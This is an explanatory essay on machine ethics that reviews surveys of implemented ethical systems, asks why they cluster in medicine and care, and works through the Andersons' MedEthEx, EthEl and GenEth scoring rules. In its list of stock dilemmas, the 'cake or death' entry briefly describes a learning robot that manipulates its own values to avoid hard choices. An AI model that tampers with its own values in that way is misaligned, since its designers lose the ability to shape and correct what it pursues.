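# Why machine ethics has been built for few domains, and why autonomous vehicles and healthcare robots face different ethical expectations

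## What it means to build ethics into a machine, and why the domain matters

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines themselves act within ethical limits. Its researchers come from computer science and moral philosophy, and they study software as well as robots, including programs that advise nurses and cars that drive themselves. The field is distinct from the ethics of how people use machines. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) makes this distinction by treating AI systems first as objects, the tools that people make and use, and then as subjects, which must themselves act ethically. For example, machine ethics covers how long a care robot should wait before telling a doctor that a patient has stopped taking her pills, because somebody has to settle this in the robot's design or give the robot a way to decide. It does not cover whether a hospital may sell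 the robot's data, which is a question about the hospital's conduct.

Researchers have several reasons for trying to build ethics into machines. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), many fear the harm that increasingly autonomous machines could do. Others expect that trying to program an ethical theory will improve the theory, and a few think that robots may one day behave better than people. Some authors object that a machine should not act alone wherever people disagree about the right thing to do. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that keeping the machine idle is also a moral decision. For example, a ban on autonomous cars would allow any accidents that those cars could have prevented.

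Much of the literature is purely philosophical. An implemented system is a proposal that someone has turned into at least a formal model, a program or a robot. Tolmeijer and colleagues also included systems that their inventors had described in enough detail for others to build.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor distinguished several senses in which a machine can be ethical. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey used in Qatar, which reduces the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount and often caps daily withdrawals, but it has no representation of honesty or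 theft.

An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles, reasons with them, and can find a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

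Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, because full agency was too ambitious a goal and implicit agency too modest. The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is blurry, and Moor (2007) conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference may sometimes be one of degree. A car with a fixed command to brake for pedestrians is an implicit agent. A car that compares the harm each possible path would bring to each road user is closer to an explicit agent, though people can reasonably disagree about how close. The classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) assessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

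In 2018 the roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield put Asimov's fictional laws into a humanoid robot. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. The computer scientist Vivek Nallur describes how the system worked in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020). Three ordinary layers of software turned a goal, such as delivering a package, into tasks and then into movements. A fourth layer simulated the robot and its surroundings. Every few seconds it predicted the results of the planned action and gave a negative score to any predicted state that broke a law, with the heaviest penalty for the first. When it predicted a violation, it interrupted the plan and set new goals, and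 the robot returned to its original task afterwards. Nallur considers this design extremely fragile, because a small mistake in the scoring code could reverse the robot's priorities.

### What to build in, and how

Anyone who designs an explicit agent has to decide what the machine should treat as right, and moral philosophers offer rival answers. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain the main ones with a scene on a subway, where teenagers harass an elderly man and a woman comes to his aid. Consequentialists judge an action by whether it maximises well-being, and they approve of hers because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. Deontologists judge an action by moral rules or duties, and the woman fulfilled the duty to help people in distress. Virtue ethicists look to the character an action displays, here benevolence and courage. Particularists doubt that any general principle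 fits every situation, so they treat rules as rough guides and would want the details of this case before saying which features matter.

The consequentialist answer comes closest to ordinary arithmetic. For each possible action, a program can take each person's pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2, say), multiply it by how long it lasts and how probable it is, and add up the results for everyone affected. It then picks the action with the highest total. The subway case can be worked through with invented figures, treating every outcome as certain. If nobody steps in, the man suffers at −2 for a whole day while three teenagers enjoy themselves at +1 for a tenth of a day each, which gives −2 + 0.3 = −1.7. If the woman steps in, she and the teenagers each have a bad tenth of a day at −1, which gives −0.4, so the program picks intervention. Finding real figures is harder. Tolmeijer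 and colleagues note that the consequences of an act are not always clear beforehand and that different measures of well-being can give different answers. It may also be wrong to add up well-being across people at all.

Designers have preferred rules, which look easier to program, although every exception makes a rule longer and two rules can conflict. Of the papers in the Zürich survey, fifteen relied on deontology alone, nine on consequentialism alone and two on particularism. None relied on virtue ethics alone, which Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of turning character traits into instructions for an application.

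After choosing an ethical theory, engineers must still decide how to build it into the machine. Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach proposed the usual division into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid implementations in 2005. In a top-down implementation, people state the principles and engineers translate them into a form that the machine can apply. One example is the ethical governor, a software component that checks a machine's proposed actions against rules and blocks or changes any that break them. In a bottom-up implementation, the machine learns from rewards or from examples that people have labelled, so nobody has to write the principles down. A hybrid implementation combines the two, for instance by letting the machine learn within fixed rules.

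Top-down machines are more predictable, but their designers must foresee the situations the rules will have to cover. Bottom-up machines may learn the wrong rule from their data or fail on cases unlike those in their training. Their designers also still have to make ethical decisions. As Nallur notes, when a program learns from rewards, someone has to design them.

### Duties that can give way

Rules that never bend sit badly with ordinary moral life, in which a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives way to an injured stranger on the road. The British philosopher W. D. Ross built a theory around this in *The Right and the Good* (1930). A prima facie duty, his central idea, is a duty that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. The list in 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) has seven entries:

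- fidelity, or keeping promises;
- reparation for one's own wrongful acts;
- gratitude;
- justice, which for Ross meant happiness in proportion to merit;
- beneficence, or promoting the good of others;
- self-improvement;
- non-maleficence, or not harming others.

None of Ross's seven duties always comes first, and he supplied no formula for weighing them. A thoughtful person can manage without one, but a program needs some procedure for deciding what to do when two duties conflict.

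In 1979 the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published a shorter list for medicine, the four principles of biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Respect for autonomy means that health workers should not interfere with a patient's effective control over her own care. Her decision is fully autonomous only if she makes it intentionally, understands her condition and the likely results of going without treatment, and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Non-maleficence forbids harming the patient, beneficence requires promoting her welfare, and justice requires a fair distribution of health services and burdens. These principles too can override one another. When a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help her, autonomy and beneficence conflict, and someone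 has to weigh them.

Comparing Ross's list with the medical one begins to show how a domain affects ethics. The medical list has no separate entries for promise-keeping, gratitude, reparation or self-improvement, but it adds respect for autonomy, which Ross did not list as a duty of its own. Both lists include justice but define it differently. A ward that treated the most deserving patients first would satisfy something like Ross's version but violate the medical one.

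### General principles and domain-specific rules

A domain is a field of use with its own tasks, affected people and norms, such as road transport or eldercare. "Maximise total well-being" is a general principle because its defenders apply it in every domain. The laws of war are domain-specific. They require attackers to distinguish military from non-military targets, so they don't help someone designing a machine that dispenses pills.

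Tolmeijer and colleagues mention two reasons for working within one domain: the appropriate action can depend on the domain, and a narrower scope makes the engineering more manageable. These reasons are independent, so a designer might confine a machine to one hospital ward because the job is easier there and still believe that the same ethics holds everywhere. Moor was thinking of the practical reason when he observed that computers work best in well-defined domains, and that an explicit ethical robot without common sense might do well enough in a limited set of situations.

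Working in a specific domain also makes a system easier to test. Nallur reports that researchers with general systems mostly test them on stock dilemmas, especially the trolley problem, in which a driver must steer a runaway trolley towards either five workers or one. A domain's professional code or laws offer a more definite standard, but they have gaps. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the law does not cover most everyday morality. For example, lying is legal in most contexts, but people would be outraged by a machine that deceived them all the time.

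Moor's doubts about Asimov show how a general rule can go wrong. A robot assistant with a strict duty to prevent harm might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because plans usually carry some risk. Much the same duty seems unobjectionable in a car's emergency brake. Moor also distinguished whether a machine can decide competently from whether it should decide at all. A robot may be able to choose a person's next meal, but she may still justifiably prefer to choose for herself.

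### The question as Nallur put it

Nallur's survey of implemented systems raises the matter of domains in a few sentences, which contain three claims:

1. The implementations sit in very few domains.
2. People expect different ethics of autonomous vehicles and of autonomous healthcare robots.
3. Researchers still treat ethics as a general matter, so that an ethical machine is one that interprets broad ideas from moral philosophy and applies them to its own domain.

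Here, an autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself for all or part of a journey, and a healthcare robot is one that treats, assists or looks after patients or older people. Nallur infers that to trust machines in several domains, people must first define concretely what ethical behaviour means in each. He suggests domain-specific ethics as an intermediate step.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people expect different ethical behaviour from autonomous vehicles and healthcare robots. If they expected the same of both, it would matter much less that machine ethics has been built for few domains, because a method that worked for healthcare robots could be used in vehicles with few changes. But Nallur asserts the difference without citing opinion research or comparing laws, and he gives no example of an act that would be right in a car and wrong in a care home.

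The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean only that the two machines should act differently. A generalist, who holds that the same principles apply in every domain, can accept this, because the same principle can require different conduct on a motorway and in a bedroom, where the facts differ. Or it could mean that the principles themselves, or at least their relative weights, differ between the domains, so that no single set of rules would suit both machines, however much they knew about the situation. Only this second, stronger reading conflicts with generalism, and it needs stronger evidence.

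Nallur's tables do not show how machine ethics systems are spread across fields of use. His comparison of ten systems includes two for care, an eldercare robot and a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, but no road vehicle. The one entry that could be mistaken for a road vehicle, listed under "UAVs" (which Nallur spells out as unmanned autonomous vehicles), is a system for an unmanned aircraft. His other table sorts systems by technique and by type of machine (robots, UAVs and cyber-physical systems, pure software), which does not identify the field of use, since a robot can work in a hospital or on a battlefield.

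The claim that machine ethics remains general has better support, because Tolmeijer and colleagues found that almost three in four of the systems they surveyed took no domain-specific approach. But this finding makes it harder to interpret the claim that machine ethics has been built for very few domains, since any clustering would have to appear among the minority of systems built for a named use.

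## Which domains the implemented systems serve, and why so few

### Thirteen systems with a named use

Only thirteen of the fifty systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues classified have a named domain, and eight of those are for medicine or home care. This count deserves more weight than the other surveys' impressions because the group chose papers by a fixed procedure. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "roboethics", and kept 37 of about 700 results. They then checked related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new that met their criteria, which brought the total to 49 papers. They included only papers whose main focus was ethical behaviour, and where an author had described similar systems several times, they kept only the most comprehensive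 account.

Their classification has fifty rows because one paper contributed two programs. Counting the rows gives these totals:

| Domain named | Systems | Share of all 50 | Share of the 13 with a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 6 | 12% | 46% |
| Home care | 2 | 4% | 15% |
| Military | 2 | 4% | 15% |
| Cars | 2 | 4% | 15% |
| Engineering | 1 | 2% | 8% |
| None | 37 | 74% | – |

The labels are a little rough. CareBot, a simulated assistant for the home, counts as medical, so it is safer to treat medicine and home care as one group. Some systems with an obvious field of use have no label. The computer scientist Louise Dennis and her colleagues built one that chooses a course of action for unmanned aircraft when the rules of civil aviation conflict. Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor designed a logic for lethal military robots. Adding these two would raise the number of systems with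 a domain to fifteen, or 30%, and medicine and home care would still account for more than half.

These figures resolve most of the apparent conflict with Nallur, who wrote that the attempts he had described were concentrated in very few domains. That is a fair description of the thirteen systems, but not of the other 37, nearly all of which have no domain. Up to 2020, machine ethics was mostly general work, and the small applied part was largely about care.

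### Two surveys that did not count

Nallur does not describe how he searched for papers. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, describe his survey as a qualitative analysis of selected prominent works rather than a systematic review. His tables may therefore include no road vehicles because of the works he chose. By 2018 researchers had published a vehicle controller with ethical constraints and a program that learned from people's votes on crash dilemmas, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found both.

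A newer survey comes from the University of New South Wales. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, set out to give a representative overview rather than an exhaustive one. They concentrated on methods for a single agent and left out algorithmic fairness and bias. They do not tally systems by domain, but they do list works that take their rules from one:

- two in medicine, using the principles of biomedical ethics;
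- two in the military, using the laws of war, the rules of engagement and just war theory;
- two on the road, using traffic laws and the British Highway Code;
- one in aviation, concerned with the Rules of the Air.

They also name engineering as a domain with its own rules, and cite three works on social norms, such as greeting people, that don't belong to any single field.

Medicine and road transport have the same number of entries on this list, but the entries are examples, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each kind of system is. Zhong and colleagues report that medicine has more works than most other domains and that most approaches are still not domain-specific. This agrees with the Zürich count, but the two sources are hardly independent, because six of the seven works listed above describe systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues had already included. The exception is a 2022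 study of the Highway Code.

### Learning systems and their toy worlds

Newer research could have spread into more domains. Vishwanath and colleagues checked one fast-growing part of it, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards and penalties. They searched seven databases for work published before 4 January 2024 and narrowed 605 results to the relevant papers, which they count as 62 in one place and 48 in another. The yearly number of papers rose from 2020 and peaked in 2023.

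Most of this work took place in toy worlds. In one common kind of experiment, several agents gather food on a grid and can share it or steal it. In another, an agent must keep out of forbidden squares. In two papers, a program learned to play Pac-Man under a rule against eating the ghosts. One team used a "public civility game" in four papers, in which agents find rubbish blocking their way and must learn to take it to a bin instead of throwing it at one another.

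Of the 34 papers that Vishwanath and colleagues sorted by setting, only two used simulations they considered moderately sophisticated, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market. A few others touched on a recognisable field, such as patients' consent to treatment or sharing water among communities. The review has no category for vehicles or healthcare. The growth in learning systems therefore added many papers but little applied work. Neither this review nor the one by Zhong and colleagues gives a count for 2025 or 2026, and the distribution may have changed since.

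### Written codes

Zhong and colleagues tentatively suggest that medicine leads because it has established principles. A programmer building a medical adviser can start from the four principles of biomedical ethics, whereas someone building a household robot must first decide what counts as ethical in a household.

We can check this idea against the thirteen systems, because Tolmeijer and colleagues summarise what each one was built on. Four of the six medical systems use all or most of the biomedical principles. Both military systems use principles from the law and ethics of war. The engineering system, SIROCCO, uses the code of ethics of the American National Society of Professional Engineers. In these three domains, seven of the nine systems start from an existing code.

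Of the four systems for home care and cars, only the vehicle controller uses an existing code, the traffic laws, and its designers added goals of their own, such as the comfort of the occupants. The other car system learned from public votes. One home robot picks the action with the highest expected utility, and the other scores each request against Asimov's laws. Zhong and colleagues observe more generally that researchers sometimes write their own rules where guidelines are less established.

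Domains with a professional code have more systems, and most of those systems use the code. This is evidence that the codes attracted the builders, but it isn't proof, because a team that chose medicine for some other reason would probably have used its ethical principles anyway.

A written code is also not enough to get systems built for a domain. The engineers' society's ethics board analysed and published some 400 cases, with recommendations for each, but they led to only one labelled system. Zhong and colleagues count engineering among the domains with less-established guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with 400 published cases. Accountants and journalists also have written codes, but the Zürich classification lists neither profession. Aviation has detailed rules, but Dennis and her colleagues ranked four ethical principles of their own for cases where those rules conflict, starting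 with not harming people.

The form of a profession's ethical code may matter as much as its existence. Medical ethics has four duties, and a program can score each one. In engineering, SIROCCO's designer had to translate whole cases into a special language before the program could compare them. This difference could help explain why more systems have been built for medicine than for engineering, although none of the surveys tests that explanation.

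### A few productive groups

The systems cluster in a few domains partly because the same people built several of them. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a medical ethics adviser in 2006 and then systems for eldercare. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an ethical governor for military robots and later worked with Jaeeun Shim on the mediator robot for people with Parkinson's disease. These two groups account for four of the thirteen systems with a named domain.

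The Andersons' share is larger in the less systematic surveys. They produced both care systems in Nallur's comparison and both biomedical works in Zhong and colleagues' list of domain-specific rules. A reader of those two surveys could easily mistake the interests of a few people for a broad movement towards medicine.

Without the four systems from these groups, the Zürich count falls to nine: three medical, two for home care, two for cars, one military and one for engineering. Care still makes up more than half, but medicine alone leads cars by only one system. Repeated work by a few groups therefore explains much of medicine's lead over the other domains, but not the larger share held by care as a whole. This explanation requires the least guesswork because anyone can check the names.

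Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the field as separate clusters of scholars who confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with other clusters. They sort these clusters by technique, such as logic programming or machine learning, so the divisions may help explain why methods spread slowly between teams, but they don't explain why a team chooses to work on medicine.

### Expert agreement and testing

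Zhong and colleagues, following the Andersons, say that biomedical ethicists tend to agree about particular dilemmas more than people in other domains do. Such agreement would help an engineer, because a program's answer to a case can be marked right or wrong if most ethicists give the same answer.

Systems built for a specific domain appear more likely to have been tested. Tolmeijer and colleagues noted whether builders had tested a system by comparing its output with the judgement of experts or laypeople, or with a set of laws. By their classification, eight of the thirteen systems with a domain had been tested this way, compared with eight of the 37 without one. Builders had compared output with expert judgement for four of the thirteen and two of the 37.

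Medicine fits the explanation less well. Researchers compared only two of the six medical systems with experts, and left one unevaluated. If they had chosen medicine because experts could test their systems, more of them would presumably have run such tests. The figures are also consistent with teams choosing a domain first and then finding that experts were available.

### Stock dilemmas in place of benchmarks

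Researchers without a domain have mostly fallen back on stock dilemmas, and they count an implementation a success if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. Nallur lists four that are in common use:

- **The trolley problem**, the most popular of them.
- **The burning room.** A robot must decide whether to risk destruction to save an object, without knowing how much its owner values it.
- **Cake or death.** A robot that is still learning its values must choose between baking a cake and killing someone. Depending on how its designers have set up the learning, it can consistently reach the obviously wrong answer, because it can manipulate its own values to avoid hard choices.
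- **The lying dilemma.** A healthcare robot finds that lying and guilt get its patient to exercise, and must decide whether the good result justifies them.

Nallur understands why engineers like these tests. They want something neutral and objective to measure a system against, and nobody has offered them a better alternative. He concedes that the set of dilemmas may apply only in limited domains and may reflect the biases of the technologists who use it. Adding dilemmas from more domains would make the set less narrow, but it would not answer the objection that dilemmas are poor tests. Dilemmas are hard because thoughtful people disagree about them, so there is no agreed answer to grade a system against. The cases are also mostly extreme, and a care robot that handles the trolley problem well may still give its patient reminders at the wrong time every morning.

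Reliance on dilemmas probably helps explain why 37 systems have no domain. A team that can test its system on a trolley problem doesn't need to find a hospital or learn traffic law. This reliance does little to explain why so many of the other systems are built for care, since only the lying dilemma is set in care.

In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues found no shared benchmark for machine ethics, meaning a fixed set of cases with agreed answers on which different systems could be compared. The field had no standard tasks, few data sets and no consensus on the correct output. They called for benchmarks specific to each domain, built from typical cases, with answers that the domain's experts agree on. They considered creating these benchmarks as important as building the machines.

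Progress since then has been uneven. Zhong and colleagues found that nearly half of the top-down papers they examined had no evaluation, and that many researchers still set their own criteria. Vishwanath and colleagues found that teams working on reinforcement learning rarely shared a test setting. These teams generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, rather than with another ethical design. Beating such a baseline shows that the ethical component has an effect, but not which ethical design is better.

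Some shared tests now exist, such as ETHICS, a data set of everyday situations covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common-sense morality. It excludes ambiguous cases, which avoids the main problem with dilemmas. But ETHICS is also general, so a hospital could learn little from a high score about how a system would handle a patient who refuses her tablets. General benchmarks give teams no more reason to specialise than the trolley problem did.

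### Narrow scope, funding and crashes

Arkin defended a narrow scope on the ground that it keeps the job manageable. This is direct evidence, because it is a builder's account of his own choice. It explains why someone might pick a single domain but not which one, since the same reason applies equally to a classroom, a bank or a battlefield. It also can't have persuaded many people, because about three-quarters of the systems have no domain. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues were still urging researchers to divide the problem up. Tolmeijer and colleagues also favour domain-specific work, but caution that a process that works in one domain may not transfer to another.

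Funding may help explain why the systems serve so few domains, since armies and health services both have money to spend on research, but this is a guess because none of the surveys sorts systems by who paid for them. The only relevant fact is that the Swiss defence department partly funded the Zürich survey itself, which shows an army's interest in the subject but not who paid for the care robots. If military money had strongly shaped the field, one might also expect more than two or three military systems out of fifty.

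There is even less evidence that public attention to car crashes explains which systems were built. If it did, there should be many car systems, but the Zürich group found two. Both appeared in 2016 or later, a decade after the Andersons' medical adviser, which would fit a growing interest in self-driving cars. But the system that learned from public votes used invented dilemmas from an online experiment, not real accidents, and no survey connects either system to a crash. Publicity may have encouraged philosophical debate about cars more than it increased the number of programs.

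### Energy, education and finance

Some large fields of automation, such as energy, hardly appear in the counts. Vishwanath and colleagues found one grid simulation, and Zhong and colleagues describe Ethical Smart Grid, an open-source test environment. Its agents represent a grid's inhabitants, who consume and distribute energy, and researchers can check whether a learning program shares the resulting comfort fairly. The simulation and the test environment have two authors in common, Rémy Chaput and Salima Hassas. As in medicine, much of the domain's presence depends on one group that continued its work. These energy projects were developed without anything like the biomedical principles, so a ready-made code of ethics may help a domain but isn't required.

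Education does not appear in the Zürich classification or in Zhong and colleagues' list of domain-specific rules. This is weak evidence that ethics in educational software has been neglected. Someone who designs tutoring software that avoids humiliating a slow pupil may think of it as good teaching and never use the words "machine ethics". The Zürich group would then miss a paper about that software in their search, or exclude it because ethical behaviour was not its main focus.

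Finance is the clearest example of how the count of domains depends on how they are named. Tolmeijer and colleagues open their survey with four human jobs that machines are taking over: driver, credit assessor, doctor and soldier. Their classification includes systems for all of these except the credit assessor. The later review has only one system for the very large finance industry, a market simulation that trains a trading agent not to "spoof", which means misleading other traders by placing orders it

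 plans to cancel.

Researchers often study automated lending as a matter of algorithmic fairness, asking, for instance, whether a program approves equally reliable borrowers from different groups at the same rate. Zhong and colleagues deliberately left fairness out, and the Zürich search terms did not include it. Yet a lending program that must stay within a fairness limit is acting within an ethical limit, much as a car is when it must keep a certain distance from cyclists. Counting such programs might well put finance ahead of cars.

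## A medical ethics adviser that became an eldercare robot

The largest body of work on ethical machines for care comes from Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built four systems between 2006 and 2018. MedEthEx advised health workers whose patients refused treatment. EthEl was a prototype that decided for itself when to remind someone to take her medicine. GenEth helps ethicists write principles for any domain, including driving. The last system put such a principle into a small humanoid eldercare robot. All four score each possible action against a list of duties, and they learn how to rank conflicting duties from cases on which ethicists agree. Because the Andersons applied this method beyond medicine, their work gives some idea of how much of an ethics built for care can be reused in other domains.

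### Why the Andersons chose medicine

The Andersons started with a general program called JEREMY, described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). It applies consequentialism by calculating from a user's rough estimates of each action's consequences. The team found the theory unacceptable because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

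They preferred Ross's prima facie duties, but Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, which allows people to rationalise whatever they already want to do. The team therefore wanted a program that could learn a procedure for resolving conflicts. They give five reasons for trying this in medicine first:

- four duties are easier to manage than Ross's seven;
- one member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics;
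- health workers usually have the information needed to judge which duties a case involves;
- biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do;
- medical research and an ageing population were creating an urgent need for advice.

Most of these reasons concern medicine itself, but the second depends on who happened to be on the team. This supports the earlier suggestion that a few people's interests helped determine which domains the systems cluster in.

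The team also chose to build an adviser before building a machine that acts. They expected the public to accept advice more easily, and an adviser can leave the hard cases to its user.

### How MedEthEx scores a refusal

MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. Three of the four biomedical principles bear on this choice, and the team left out the fourth, justice.

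The health worker answers questions about the case, and the program turns the answers into a score for each duty under each action:

- **Non-maleficence** runs from −2, if the action will probably lead to severe but preventable harm, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
- **Beneficence** runs from −2, if the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly, to +2, if this action probably will.
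- **Respect for autonomy** has three possible values. Trying again scores −1. Accepting scores +1 if the worker thinks the patient's decision is less than fully autonomous, and +2 if she thinks it is fully autonomous.

In the team's main example, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. His long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medication. The scores are:

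| Action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The program uses only the differences in the bottom row. Accepting the refusal is four points worse on harm and four on benefit, but three points better on autonomy. The team answers that the health worker should accept the refusal, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body even if he will probably die.

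### Learning a principle from four cases

The antibiotic case was one of four from which MedEthEx learned. The differences below are the better action's scores minus the other action's:

| Case | Better action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, refused on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, refused because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
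| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, refused by a man who has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery for a large facial growth, refused out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

MedEthEx learned from these cases by inductive logic programming, a technique for finding general rules that fit a set of examples. The team gave the program each case as a correct example and the same case with the actions swapped as an incorrect one. It then searched for rules that were true of all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It found four, and one action is preferable to another if any of them holds:

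1. It is at least 3 points better on autonomy.
2. It is at most 1 point worse on non-maleficence, 3 points worse on beneficence and 1 point worse on autonomy.
3. It is at least 1 point better on non-maleficence and at most 2 points worse on autonomy.
4. It is at least 3 points better on beneficence and at most 2 points worse on autonomy.

The antibiotic case satisfies the first rule. Anderson and colleagues explain that, under the whole principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

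The team concluded that giving each duty a fixed weight, though simpler, could not capture how the duties interact. No set of positive weights fits both the chemotherapy and antibiotic training cases. In the chemotherapy case, two points each of non-maleficence and beneficence must outweigh two points of autonomy, so the first two duties together must weigh more than autonomy. In the antibiotic case, three points of autonomy must outweigh four points each of the other two duties, so autonomy must weigh more than those two together.

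The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of potential harm, three of potential benefit and two of patient autonomy. The four rules favour accepting the patient's refusal in 11 cases and trying again in seven. Four training cases were enough to cover the other 14, which the team counts as a strength of the method. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the first rule alone settles the nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous.

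The team took its correct answers from the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The system was never used on a real refusal, and according to Nallur, it was a proof of concept that nobody tested with human users in a working setting.

### When to remind, wait or call someone

EthEl, which followed in 2008, used a principle of this kind to choose its own actions. The Andersons wrote in Scientific American in 2010 that their robot used an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take medication. It also needed a way to respond when she refused. Repeated reminders can become nagging, calling the doctor may feel like a betrayal, and doing nothing may let her come to harm.

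A simplified example shows how the scores can produce each response. It uses MedEthEx's four rules and invented figures. Suppose a dose is due at 9 am and a doctor has told the robot how quickly a delay starts to matter. The robot compares interfering with leaving the patient alone, and it calls the overseer (the person responsible for her care) only after she has refused a reminder. The scores are for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order:

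| Situation | Interfere | Leave her alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am: the delay costs her a little benefit | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Wait |
| Noon: the delay costs her a lot of benefit | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Remind |
| 1 pm: she refuses, wrongly sure that she has taken it, and some harm is likely | +1, +2, −1 | −1, −2, +1 | Notify the overseer |

At 10 am, leaving her alone is 2 points worse on beneficence and 2 points better on autonomy, which satisfies the second rule. At noon, interfering is 4 points better on beneficence and 2 points worse on autonomy, which satisfies the fourth rule. By 1 pm, interfering is also 2 points better on non-maleficence, so the third rule applies as well.

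Now suppose that at 1 pm she fully understands her situation and doesn't want the tablet. Leaving her alone scores +2 on autonomy, 3 points better than interfering. Under the first rule, the robot must then drop the matter, even if the tablet is keeping her alive.

This is reasonable advice for a nurse who has talked to the patient, but much riskier for a robot that may have misjudged how well she understands. According to AZoRobotics, the Andersons' robot is more cautious and might insist that a patient take medicine she could not do without, or report her refusal to a human overseer.

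A robot also soon faces comparisons that MedEthEx's rules were not meant to cover. Suppose one action is a point better than another on both non-maleficence and beneficence, but a point worse on autonomy. Under the second rule, each action is then preferable to the other. Anderson and colleagues accept that this part of the principle is somewhat speculative and would revise it if a contrary case appeared. A robot with many possible actions therefore needs a principle trained on many more cases.

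### GenEth and the assisted car

In 2006 the team expected each field of applied ethics to have its own set of prima facie duties. GenEth puts that idea into practice. It starts without any duties, whereas MedEthEx's designers gave it three. An ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features and identifies the better action (Anderson and Anderson 2014, *GenEth*). The program then infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must add a feature or use a finer scale to separate them.

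In their worked example, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car's automated control must decide whether to take over.

In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. Taking over and not taking over score the same on preventing a collision and staying in lane, but not taking over scores two points better on the driver's autonomy, and the ethicist prefers not taking over. The program starts with a principle so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other, then tightens it just enough to exclude the wrong answer, that taking over is preferable. Under the resulting principle, an action is preferable unless it is two points worse on autonomy.

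In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist now wants the car to take over, which is two points better on staying in lane but two points worse on autonomy. The first principle gives the wrong answer, so the program tightens it and adds that an action is also preferable if it is at least one point better on staying in lane. Later cases involve speeding and imminent harm to people. Under the principle learned from all six cases, the car should generally prevent speeding but should not take over from a driver rushing a passenger to hospital.

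Respect for autonomy carries less weight in the driving principle than in MedEthEx. In MedEthEx, a patient's fully autonomous refusal of treatment prevails even when the patient will probably die. Under the driving principle, preventing a collision or imminent harm justifies taking control, however much this interferes with the driver. This contrast looks like the kind of example that Nallur's claim about cars and healthcare robots lacked.

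However, the example supports only the weaker reading of his claim. A driver who fails to brake for a pedestrian has not made a considered decision about his own body, and somebody else may die. Those facts could lead someone who applied the same principles in both domains to reach both verdicts. The six cases include no driver who knowingly accepts a serious risk to himself alone, so they can't show whether the duties carry different weights on the road.

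### Five ethicists and 28 questions

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which checks whether ethicists choose the same action as the system when they face the same dilemma. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took the test, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. For each question, most of the ethicists agreed with the system.

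One of the five ethicists worked on the project, and she agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed with it on 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases. Agreement on a training case shows that other ethicists share the verdict the system learned from, but not that the principle works in new situations.

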